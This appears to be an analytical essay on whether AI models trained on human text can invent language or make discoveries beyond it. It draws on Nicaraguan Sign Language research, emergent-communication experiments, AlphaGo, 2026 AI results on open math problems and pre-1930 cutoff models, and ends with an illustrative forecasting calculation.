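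The researchers showed an animated cartoon to 30 deaf signers and filmed each one telling the story to another person. Ten had joined the signing community before 1984, ten between 1984 and 1993, and ten after 1993. All had started signing at age six or younger. Ten hearing people told the story in Spanish, and the researchers analyzed only their gestures. For every expression that included both manner and path, the researchers recorded whether the person showed them in a single movement, in sequence, or both ways.

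| Group | Manner and path in one movement | Manner and path in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing Spanish speakers (gestures) | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

(The last two rows add up to more than 100% because one expression could include both forms.)

The signs still looked much like the gestures of hearing people, but the signers combined them differently. The first cohort introduced sequences that hearing people's gestures lacked, and the second made sequences the usual form. In the short term this made signing less clear, since "roll" followed by "descend" could also mean that something rolled and then went down.

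Some signers got around this by making one sign before and after another, as in "roll descend roll", to show that the two things happened at the same time. Four signers in the first cohort used this pattern, seven in the second and six in the third. The hearing speakers never did. Signers could also put one such pattern inside another, as in "waddle, roll descend roll, waddle". This is the kind of nesting that Berwick and Chomsky consider the core of language.

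Each group had only ten people, so small differences, such as the one between the second and third cohorts, mean little. But the gap between the first and second cohorts is large, and probably not because the older signers were worse at telling stories. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* found that the two cohorts conveyed equally many characters' points of view. The researchers also had to assume that adults in the first cohort still signed much as they had in their teens. If those adults had since picked up habits from younger signers, the original gap would have been even wider.

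Senghas and colleagues conclude that children tend to break what they see into parts and put the parts in order, even when the people around them don't. Similarly, young children learning American Sign Language often produce separate signs for manner and path at first, although adults can show both in one movement.

### What the children started with

The children had no language to copy, but they had human brains, a lifetime of seeing hearing people gesture and, most importantly, each other. The second cohort also had the first cohort's signing, in which about a quarter of the relevant expressions were already sequences. Strictly speaking, only the first cohort started without examples, and it got only part of the way.

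Deaf people who never joined a signing community, known as homesigners, show how much it matters to have other signers to talk to. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* explains that they spend their lives gesturing to hearing people, who use those gestures with them but never with each other. They have the same kind of brain as the children in Managua and just as little language to copy. Yet *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that they don't usually express manner and path one after the other. In a study of Turkish homesigners, about half of their descriptions of motion events combined the two in a single movement, and about 35% showed only the path.

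A single brain therefore doesn't have the full ability to invent a language. Inventing one seems to require a group of learners who use the same signs with each other, and probably new children who learn from the older ones. This resembles Christiansen and Chater's account, in which languages take shape as each generation learns from the last. But the children also added structure that the gestures didn't have, and Senghas and colleagues say their results conflict with any theory in which culture alone passes on the basic features of language and the learner's mind contributes nothing to them.

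The case also doesn't closely replicate the origin of language, because these children's ancestors had used language for tens of thousands of years. Senghas and colleagues suggest that once languages had separate, ordered parts, evolution would have favored children who naturally looked for such parts. If so, some of the Managua children's ability is a result of earlier language. The first speakers may have had much less of this ability and may have needed far longer than two decades to create a language. We can't infer from the children's success that the first language was easy to create, or that it depended on a brain like theirs.

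### Is an untrained network a fair comparison?

Byrnes imagines a model with random weights and no grammatical text to learn from. It would certainly fail, but its failure would be little evidence about whether networks can create a language. A system trained to predict text can't learn grammar without grammatical text, and this one also has nobody to talk to and gains nothing from being understood. Anyone who accepts the inherited-text argument already believes that a model's language comes from its training text.

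Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the brain as the product of nested optimization processes, with evolution as the outermost. A network with random weights has been through nothing comparable. If pretraining does part of what evolution did for the brain, as Karpathy suggests, then a network trained without human text lacks both examples to learn from and its substitute for evolution.

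Byrnes answers that most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out as a fairly uniform learning system with random connections. On that view, evolution gave children a method of learning, as Patel also argued, and language models lack that method. This would make the comparison fairer, but it depends on a disputed theory of the brain and leaves out motives. Children want food, company and help, so a group of them has constant reasons to communicate. Byrnes accepts that an AI with the right learning method would still need suitable rewards and surroundings.

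A trained model is no better as a substitute for the children, because its training data already includes grammars of many languages and descriptions of invented ones such as Esperanto. If developers asked a group of such models to create a new language, the result might be impressive, but nobody could tell how much of it came from the training data.

A fairer test would begin with networks that had learned to see, move and cooperate without any human language. Experimenters could give a group of them a way to signal and tasks that none could do alone, then periodically replace older members with new learners. If grammar developed over successive groups, that would undermine Byrnes's example. Repeated failure would support him, though he would still have to rule out the possibility that the networks' world was too simple to need grammar.

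### Networks that made up a code

A reader replied to Byrnes by citing a much smaller experiment of this kind. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) trained neural networks to communicate without showing them any human language. The reader asked whether a larger version would produce a shared grammatical language.

The networks controlled simple agents that moved around a flat simulated world with colored landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the green landmark, and all agents shared the same reward. Only the first agent knew the goal and only the second could carry it out, so they did best by communicating. At each moment an agent could send one of up to 20 symbols, which had no meaning at the start.

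The agents came to use particular symbols for actions, landmark colors and other agents, and combined them into messages such as "go to" followed by "blue". When there were two agents, the symbol for "go to" tended to come first, because the listener could start moving toward the middle of the landmarks before hearing which one to visit. In tests, the average score for moving was −0.39 with symbols and −0.92 without them (higher is better). When Mordatch and Abbeel took the symbols away and let the agents see each other, the agents pointed with their gaze or led each other to the target, much as people without a common language do.

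This code is very far from a language. The agents had three possible actions, one of which was to do nothing. They never needed to discuss the past, something out of sight, or what another agent believed. With three agents, the symbols had no fixed order and each added its meaning independently, so nothing in the code worked like "roll descend roll". There was so little to talk about that a separate symbol for each whole message would have been enough. No new learners arrived to reshape the code the way the second cohort reshaped signing in Managua.

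The researchers also helped a great deal. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017), an account of the same work, explains that the agents often invented codes whose parts didn't combine. Some repeated one symbol with pauses, like Morse code, and others used a single symbol for a whole sentence. The researchers slightly penalized every symbol, favored finishing quickly and rewarded reusing popular symbols, which pushed the agents toward short messages made of reusable parts.

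The training method gave the agents help that our ancestors lacked, which removed much of the chicken-and-egg problem that Byrnes described in 2020. All the agents ran copies of the same network, so every adjustment changed speakers and listeners together. During training, the program could also calculate how a slightly different message would have improved the shared score, then alter the network to send it.

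Byrnes replied, correctly, that these networks have almost nothing to do with language models, and that his point was about imitation, which the experiment didn't use. The experiment is still relevant to forecasts, because developers can also train networks without imitation. It shows that networks can settle on shared symbols without human examples when the training rewards it. But its world has three actions, which is too few to test whether networks could go on to develop grammar.

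### Two programs that learned Go

People often cite the history of computer Go when arguing about what a learner can do without human examples. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from their games. It then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017, and DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. It began by making random moves against itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but was a weaker player.

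Byrnes compares the kind of AI he expects to AlphaZero, a later program that also learned without human games. Such a system would have to reach human understanding from nothing, but it could then go further with little extra effort. But AlphaGo started from human games and still beat a human champion, so a learner that begins with imitation can move beyond it.

Go is a weak guide to language in either case. Its rules are exact, every game ends with a clear result, and a computer can play complete games against itself. A winning move is good even if no person would have thought of it. Language has no such fixed score. A word is useful only if other people understand it, so networks that developed a perfect language of their own would still have to learn English before they could help an English speaker. Even in the simulated world of colored landmarks, where the researchers could define success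 exactly, the agents found ways to succeed without combining words.

People invented Go and decided what counted as winning before either program played it. The programs' success shows that machines can discover excellent strategies for a problem that somebody has defined. To create a language or a new branch of science, people also had to find out what the problem was.

### One ability or two

Developers don't need AI to create another first language, so the objection matters only if invention capacity also lets people do new science.

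Creating a grammar and making scientific discoveries seem to be different abilities, since people tend to do them at different ages. Senghas and colleagues think the processes that produced the new sign language become less available after adolescence, because the first cohort never fully acquired the changes that younger children made. Adults, however, make most scientific discoveries. They usually do so deliberately, by testing ideas and rejecting those that fail, while the children in Managua weren't trying to design a grammar. A machine might therefore be good at one of these and incapable of the other.

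Language may also supply some of the abilities that science needs. Earlier research found that first-cohort signers were slow to understand that another person can believe something untrue. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* uses the case of deaf adults outside the signing community to argue that watching people interact isn't enough to develop this understanding without language. If language helps people acquire ways of thinking, a model that learns a mature language might acquire some of them too, but models learn so differently from people that the human evidence can't settle this.

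The abilities may also share a source. Humans are the only known species with either full language or science, and the same brain design produced both. In Berwick and Chomsky's account, Merge began as part of a system for thought, so the change that made grammar possible would also have made new kinds of reasoning possible. Breaking something familiar into parts and recombining them could help both a child watching a gesture and a chemist looking at a reaction. The capacity could work differently in adults and still depend on the same change in the brain.

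How much the third objection should worry a forecaster depends on which of these views is right. If the capacity to invent matters only for creating language, AI can do without it, because people have already created language. If new science depends on the same capacity, and training on text doesn't provide an equivalent, AI would still lack something it needs. In that case, if evolving the capacity was the hard step, the improbability of that step could still apply to AI.

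## Checking whether models add to the culture they inherit

If language models lack the capacity that let people create language and science, they should produce little of value that people had not already written. For years nobody could check this properly, because the models made too many mistakes to do research. In 2026 they began to solve math problems that had been open for decades, so we now have some evidence, mostly from mathematics.

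### The claim that imitation has a ceiling

Byrnes argued in 2025 that language models get nearly all their power from imitation learning, which means learning to reproduce what people wrote in the same situation. He thinks imitation makes a model capable quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, and that it's unclear how developers would get much further. He contrasts this with people, who can work out how to run a restaurant as they go. Developers who wanted a language model to run one would probably collect files and emails from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in, neither of which human owners need.

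The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes language models as emulating humanity's collective intelligence, not the intelligence of one person. A model can therefore know far more than any individual. But he expects progress on abilities that come from the text, such as knowing the law, to slow near the best human performance, because there is nothing better to copy. He thinks abilities that come from the training process itself, such as generalizing from patterns, could go well past the human level. He also expects developers to add other methods, so the slowdown he describes applies to copying human text, not to AI as a whole.

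Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a related argument in *Science* in 2025. They classify large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that other people have gathered. They think it's a mistake to treat such a model as an intelligent agent. Their view doesn't rule out models adding to the culture they inherit, just as someone who reads two library books that nobody had read together may learn something that neither author knew.

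### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

One reply to the ceiling claim, associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a predictor may need more skill than the writer it predicts. Suppose a mathematician uses a computer to multiply two large prime numbers, then writes down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model must factor a large number, which is vastly harder than multiplying. Similarly, a chemist who reports an experiment only has to write down what she saw, but a model predicting her results has to work out what would happen. The pretraining penalty keeps falling as predictions improve, long after the model has matched the writer's skill.

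This is right about what training rewards, but a model may not learn everything that training rewards. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token. Cotton-Barratt expects, for example, that even an excellent model would get the remainder wrong if it had to divide a 352-digit number by a 219-digit one and answer at once. Passages that require such calculations are also rare, so a model can usually lower its penalty more by learning something ordinary. A model can do more calculation by writing out the steps first, but people usually publish their answers without most of the steps, so it has fewer examples to imitate.

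### Learning from what succeeds

Reinforcement learning is a better reply because it doesn't depend on copying anyone. For example, mathematical proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A model writes many attempts, and training reinforces the few that pass the check, whether or not anyone has written them before.

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that AI should learn mainly this way, from the results of its own actions. They agree that human data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated about a hundred million more. A reader made much the same point to Byrnes, adding that results in the economy and nature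 can also be used to score an attempt when nobody knows the answer in advance.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from, which is why pretraining comes first. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A hundred attempts give a 63% chance if p is 1%, but only a 0.01% chance if p is one in a million. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem through self-play, since one side wins every game. Pretraining on human text therefore influences which discoveries a model can reach. Practice on easier problems can also raise p on harder ones, though we can't tell from the formula how far this can go.

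### What should count as a discovery

A discovery counts against the ceiling only if it was absent from the text the model trained on, which is hard to establish. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had only just come to light. A model could have learned such a solution from its training text while the problem was still listed as open.

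The pieces of a solution may already exist even when no complete solution does. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's point that contamination comes in degrees. At one extreme, a model repeats a published proof. Toward the other, it combines known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. The First Proof project avoids published solutions by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet put online. In its second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and sent the answers to expert referees, who accepted at least one answer for 7 of the 10 problems.

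Someone other than the developer should also check the result. In mathematics, Lean can do much of this checking, but it checks only the formal statement it is given. People still have to decide whether that statement matches the original problem and whether the result is new and important. In most other sciences, somebody has to repeat an experiment.

Finally, we need to know how much people contributed. They may have chosen the problem, suggested an approach, or picked one good answer out of thousands. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal version of its model GPT-6 Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI employees helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, while the model produced the mathematical arguments. But Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company hadn't revealed how many other problems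 it had tried without success.

Choosing the question can be a large contribution. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, passes on a report that two models already on the market could also prove one of the ten results when asked. He concludes that the main barrier is often asking the right question. He may be right, but the people who asked those models already knew that an AI could solve the problem, which nobody knew before Astra solved it.

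A single proof that meets all three tests is enough to show that a model can go beyond its training text, even if the model fails on many other problems. The failure rate matters more for how useful the model is. A company that needs reliable results should care whether a model solves one problem in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Sixty-eight problems that Erdős left behind

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test, FrontierMath Erdős, to meet these standards. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult, and included only those that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It worked alone, without internet access, but had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier.

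Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The researchers gave Astra extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. The extra attempts don't count toward the benchmark score, so the table lists them separately.

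| Problem | Outcome | Solved within the fixed budget? | Successes in all attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | Yes | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | No | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. Suppose you want n different whole numbers such that no two groups of them have the same total. Powers of two work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers, the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like.

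Erdős also seems to have guessed wrong about problem 74. He and two colleagues suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed under any version of the condition they set, but Astra proved that it can't exist under some versions. A model that repeated the opinions in its training text would have given Erdős's answer both times. Astra's six solutions appear to use three different arguments, which would be odd if it were reproducing a proof from its training text. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that they have only looked at the arguments briefly.

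Astra completed two to five attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and solved none of them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, describes AI breakthroughs on problems like these as "real but still fairly uncommon". The scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the ordinary version could cite.

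According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. Every model that Epoch had tested by then had a published training cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved any of the problems. So the models can't have learned the solutions from their training text, unless a forgotten paper already contained one.

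### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Two of the best-known claims, about the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, didn't come from that procedure, and people edited the zeta function manuscript for readability.

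Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error ruined the argument in one manuscript and the construction that two others relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, and that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, including solutions to problems on Bloom's list. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several famous problems that the manuscripts claim to settle, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, and notes that mathematicians had not yet confirmed these claims.

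Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects mathematicians' reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious, among those that Lean hasn't checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

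OpenAI hasn't met the test about human contributions as well as Epoch did. IBTimes Australia reports that the company didn't publish its prompts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether an employee suggested an approach.

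The most famous claim is hard to judge, even though it comes with a Lean proof. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to the company, finding the solution took 88 hours and formalizing and verifying it took 17. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

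There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that the company denied it. Lean can't settle this, because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

On October 26 OpenAI claimed three more results. It published the model's work on two, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework in physics. OpenAI gave that 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it's correct before they release it, according to Hindustan Times. The third result shouldn't count for much until the proof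 is released.

The Epoch results would be enough to make the case against a ceiling even if these famous claims failed and OpenAI had to withdraw all its unchecked manuscripts. Their method is public, an independent checker accepted the formal proofs, and no human gave guidance during the work.

### Outside mathematics

Evidence from other fields is thinner. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in its input. Only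 the 62.7% is comparable with other companies' scores, because the standard harness is the same for every company's models.

The result is evidence against the idea that models can handle only situations that people have described to them. But as with Go, people had already decided what counted as winning, and here an ordinary person can work out what that is. Learning the rules of a new game is very different from making a discovery that no person has made.

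In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to scientific work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

Two cases are very few, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the contrast with mathematics is what one would expect if models depend on a clear score. A proof checker gives a definite answer within minutes. For an open-ended question about AI, a researcher has to decide which experiment would be informative and whether the result means anything, and no program can grade those decisions during training.

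### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A cleaner way to test for discovery is to train a model only on text from before a certain year, then see whether it can find something that people discovered later. *AI Like It's 1930* (Bilder, 2025) proposes that users' prompts must not contain any terms or ideas from after the cutoff. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

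Experts may need years to decide whether a new AI result contains an important idea. If a model with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, they could tell immediately, because we already know the theory and how much it mattered. The researchers could also be confident that the theory wasn't in the training text, provided they had really kept later text out.

Keeping modern information out of a model trained on old text has proved difficult. *Introducing talkie* (Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Old books can come with modern introductions and footnotes, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later training can also introduce modern influences.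 The researchers used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie learned the modern style of answering in lists.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went further to keep their model, TypewriterLM, in its period. They removed library stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses from the scans. To teach it to follow instructions, they used only answers made from words in a pre-1913 source, plus a few common function words. As they hoped, TypewriterLM was worse at predicting descriptions of events after 1913 than descriptions of earlier ones, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such drop.

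So far these models have shown only modest abilities. Levine and colleagues gave talkie and similar models examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new programs. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it had learned the idea of undoing an operation. Larger versions did better, but models trained on the web did far better still.

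Another project comes closer to a test of discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, with added reinforcement learning in which it has to reason about why the old physics fails to explain certain observations, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. This gives the model a good deal of help, though, because the developer already knew which observations to pick. A physicist in 1900 knew of many odd results and couldn't tell which ones would overturn the theory and which were bad measurements.

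We can't conclude much from these models' failure to rediscover modern physics, because they are too weak for us to expect it. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, Luo and colleagues report 43% for TypewriterLM, 56% for talkie, and 77% for a small modern model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. The models that solve open problems in 2026 are much stronger than that, and no one knows how to train one as strong on old text alone, so for now researchers can run the clean test only on weak models.

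### New results and new concepts

Unlike a new result, which answers a question people can already state, a new concept changes which questions they can state. Special relativity involved both. *GPT-1905*, a sister model of GPT-1900, was trained on text that includes Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons. By 1904, Lorentz had published equations that relativity still uses, and a model that derived a new consequence from them would have found a new result. Einstein also changed what people meant by "at the same time", which nobody could have looked up as an open problem. He argued that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another.

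Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about new results. FrontierMath Erdős can measure only these, because someone has to state each conjecture in Lean before the model begins. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder. People also posed the famous problems in OpenAI's release, in terms that people had invented.

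The distinction isn't sharp, because a long proof may need new ideas along the way. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". A model that solves a hard problem on its own has to find these lemmas, the intermediate results that the proof depends on. Bloom expected that solutions to his 68 problems would probably contain important new ideas, but he also warns that a small change to a known method, missed by everyone, can solve a famous problem. Astra's disproof of problem 1 uses linear algebra, and Bloom found it more natural to restate the argument using lattices (regular grids of points), but both subjects are old. Experts have only begun to work out what, if anything, is new in the five solutions.

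Models may also be starting to choose their own questions. According to Infobae, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specialized or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people contributed less than is usually assumed, although a specialized question in algebra still uses the existing concepts of algebra.

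These results refute the simplest form of the ceiling claim, at least for mathematics, because systems that began with human text have proved things that no human text contained. They don't refute Byrnes's claim about imitation, because developers also train current models with reinforcement learning, and he may be right that imitation alone would have stopped sooner. His claim matters little for forecasting the systems developers are building, but it suggests that progress beyond human knowledge will come sooner in fields where a computer can score the work.

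Models may be unable to create concepts as important as number or natural selection, and that ability may be what the human capacity for invention adds. Very few scientists ever introduce such a concept, and the ones we use took many people thousands of years to build up. Models have been solving notable open problems for less than a year, so the fact that they haven't produced a comparable concept is only weak evidence that they can't.

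## Working out how much the argument should change a forecast

A forecaster might lower her estimate of how likely human-level AI is because she thinks the origin of language may have been a hard step. To decide how much of that reduction to reverse, she has to judge how likely it is that language was a hard step, which part of it was improbable, and whether AI developers still face that part. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the examples below use illustrative values that readers can replace with their own.

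### A worked example

Say she gives a 40% chance that language was a hard step. She divides this among three of the developments that may have been improbable: getting shared conventions started, evolving a brain that could learn language, and evolving a brain that could invent it. She then estimates the chance that each is also an obstacle for AI. She gives 5% for starting conventions, because text already contains them, and 10% for learning language, because networks already learn grammar well. She gives 50% for inventing language, because she has little idea whether AI needs the human capacity for invention or already has a substitute.

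| What was improbable | Share of the 40% | Chance that this was the hard step | Chance that it binds AI if so | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shared conventions | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| A brain that could learn language | 30% | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| A brain that could invent language | 20% | 8% | 50% | 4.0% |
| Total | 100% | 40% | | 6.2% |

The chance that the step binds AI has fallen from 40% to 6.2%. To turn this into a forecast, she needs two more numbers. Suppose she thinks human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if the step doesn't bind AI, and a 10% chance if it does. If b is the chance that the step binds AI, her forecast is

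(1 − b) × 50% + b × 10%

With b at 40%, this gives 34%. With b at 6.2%, it gives 47.5%.

The example leaves out the social and ecological conditions that made language useful, because developers can reward useful abilities directly. Someone who wants to include those conditions can add a row with a small chance of binding. If the hard step was a lucky combination of parts, it belongs in the row for the part developers would find hardest to supply.

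Someone who accepts Berwick and Chomsky's view that the crucial change was in the brain would divide the 40% differently. If she assigns 20% of it to conventions, 20% to learning and 60% to invention, the chance that the step constrains AI is 13.2% and her forecast is 44.7%. Because of the argument, she still adds back most of what she had subtracted from her forecast, even though she now thinks invention was probably the improbable part.

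### Which number matters most

The table changes one part of the first example at a time.

| Change | Chance that the step binds AI | Forecast before the argument | Forecast after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 34% | 47.5% |
| Invention binds AI with a chance of 10% | 3.0% | 34% | 48.8% |
| Invention binds AI with a chance of 90% | 9.4% | 34% | 46.2% |
| 10% chance that language was a hard step | 1.6% | 46% | 49.4% |
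| 80% chance that language was a hard step | 12.4% | 18% | 45.0% |
| Forecasts of 20% if unbound and 4% if bound | 6.2% | 13.6% | 19.0% |

The size of the change depends most on how likely the forecaster thought it was that language was a hard step. At 10%, the argument adds about 3 percentage points to the forecast, while at 80% it adds 27. Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption would probably start well below 10%, so the argument would add almost nothing to their forecast.

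The final forecast depends far more on the 50%, her estimate for a world in which the step doesn't constrain AI. With that number fixed, every result in the last column is between 45% and 50%. Lowering it to 20% lowers the result to 19%. The inherited-text argument doesn't help estimate this number, which has to come from evidence about AI research, computing and money.

Among the judgments about language itself, the one about invention matters most. It accounts for 4 of the 6.2 percentage points in the first example and 12 of the 13.2 in the version that gives invention more weight. In that version, raising the chance that invention binds AI from 50% to 90% lowers the forecast to 40.9%, the lowest result of any combination tried here that keeps the starting forecast at 50%.

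The open math problems that models solved in 2026 are relevant to that row. Suppose she thinks these results were half as likely in a world where invention limits AI as in one where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the 4% then falls to about 2% and the total to 4.3%, which raises the forecast to 48.3%. If she thinks AI lacks the ability to create new concepts, and that proofs of existing conjectures are weak evidence about whether it has that ability, she should leave the 4% nearly unchanged.

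### Taking back a reduction that was never made

The 34% at the start of the example comes from assuming that any step that was hard for evolution is equally hard for engineers, which few people would defend once they noticed it. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution is inefficient at producing intelligence. It keeps generating mutations that have always been lethal, it can't exploit similarities between the effects of different mutations, and much of selection is for other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers can avoid all of these inefficiencies. They can also get stuck on a design that leads nowhere, as evolution may have, but they are better at noticing this and trying something else.

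Many forecasters never lowered their estimates to account for the difficulty of evolving language. Someone who got 50% by extending recent trends in AI should not add 13.5 points after reading about inherited text, because the systems in those trends learned from text and the trends already include whatever benefit it gave them. Adding the points would give 63.5%, which is more than the 50% she should believe if she were certain that the language step doesn't limit AI. The possibility that invention still limits AI is a reason for her to lower her estimate slightly, to 47.5%.

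The same limit applies when someone mistakes the removal of an obstacle for evidence of fast progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks human-level AI has only a 5% chance of arriving by her chosen date even without the obstacle, perhaps because she expects robotics to be slow. Proof that language isn't an obstacle for AI should then put her forecast at 5%.

Success with language models can still affect two numbers. It's evidence that a network can learn language without human evolution, which lowers b, and it may also be evidence that AI research is going well, which raises the 50%. If the 50% already reflects that success, raising it again counts the same evidence twice. One way to avoid this is to settle on the 50% first, write down the evidence behind it, and then estimate b only for what could stop current methods from continuing to work.

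She should also check whether the 50% already includes the risk of other hard steps in the evolution of the brain. Suppose there is a 20% chance that evolving early nervous systems, or the brain design of our common ancestor with octopuses, took extraordinary luck, and, if so, a 30% chance that developers would face the same problem. That adds a 6% chance of a binding step, about as much as the language step still contributes after the argument. If the 50% didn't already include this risk, and it is independent of the language risk, the forecast drops from 47.5% to about 45.3%.

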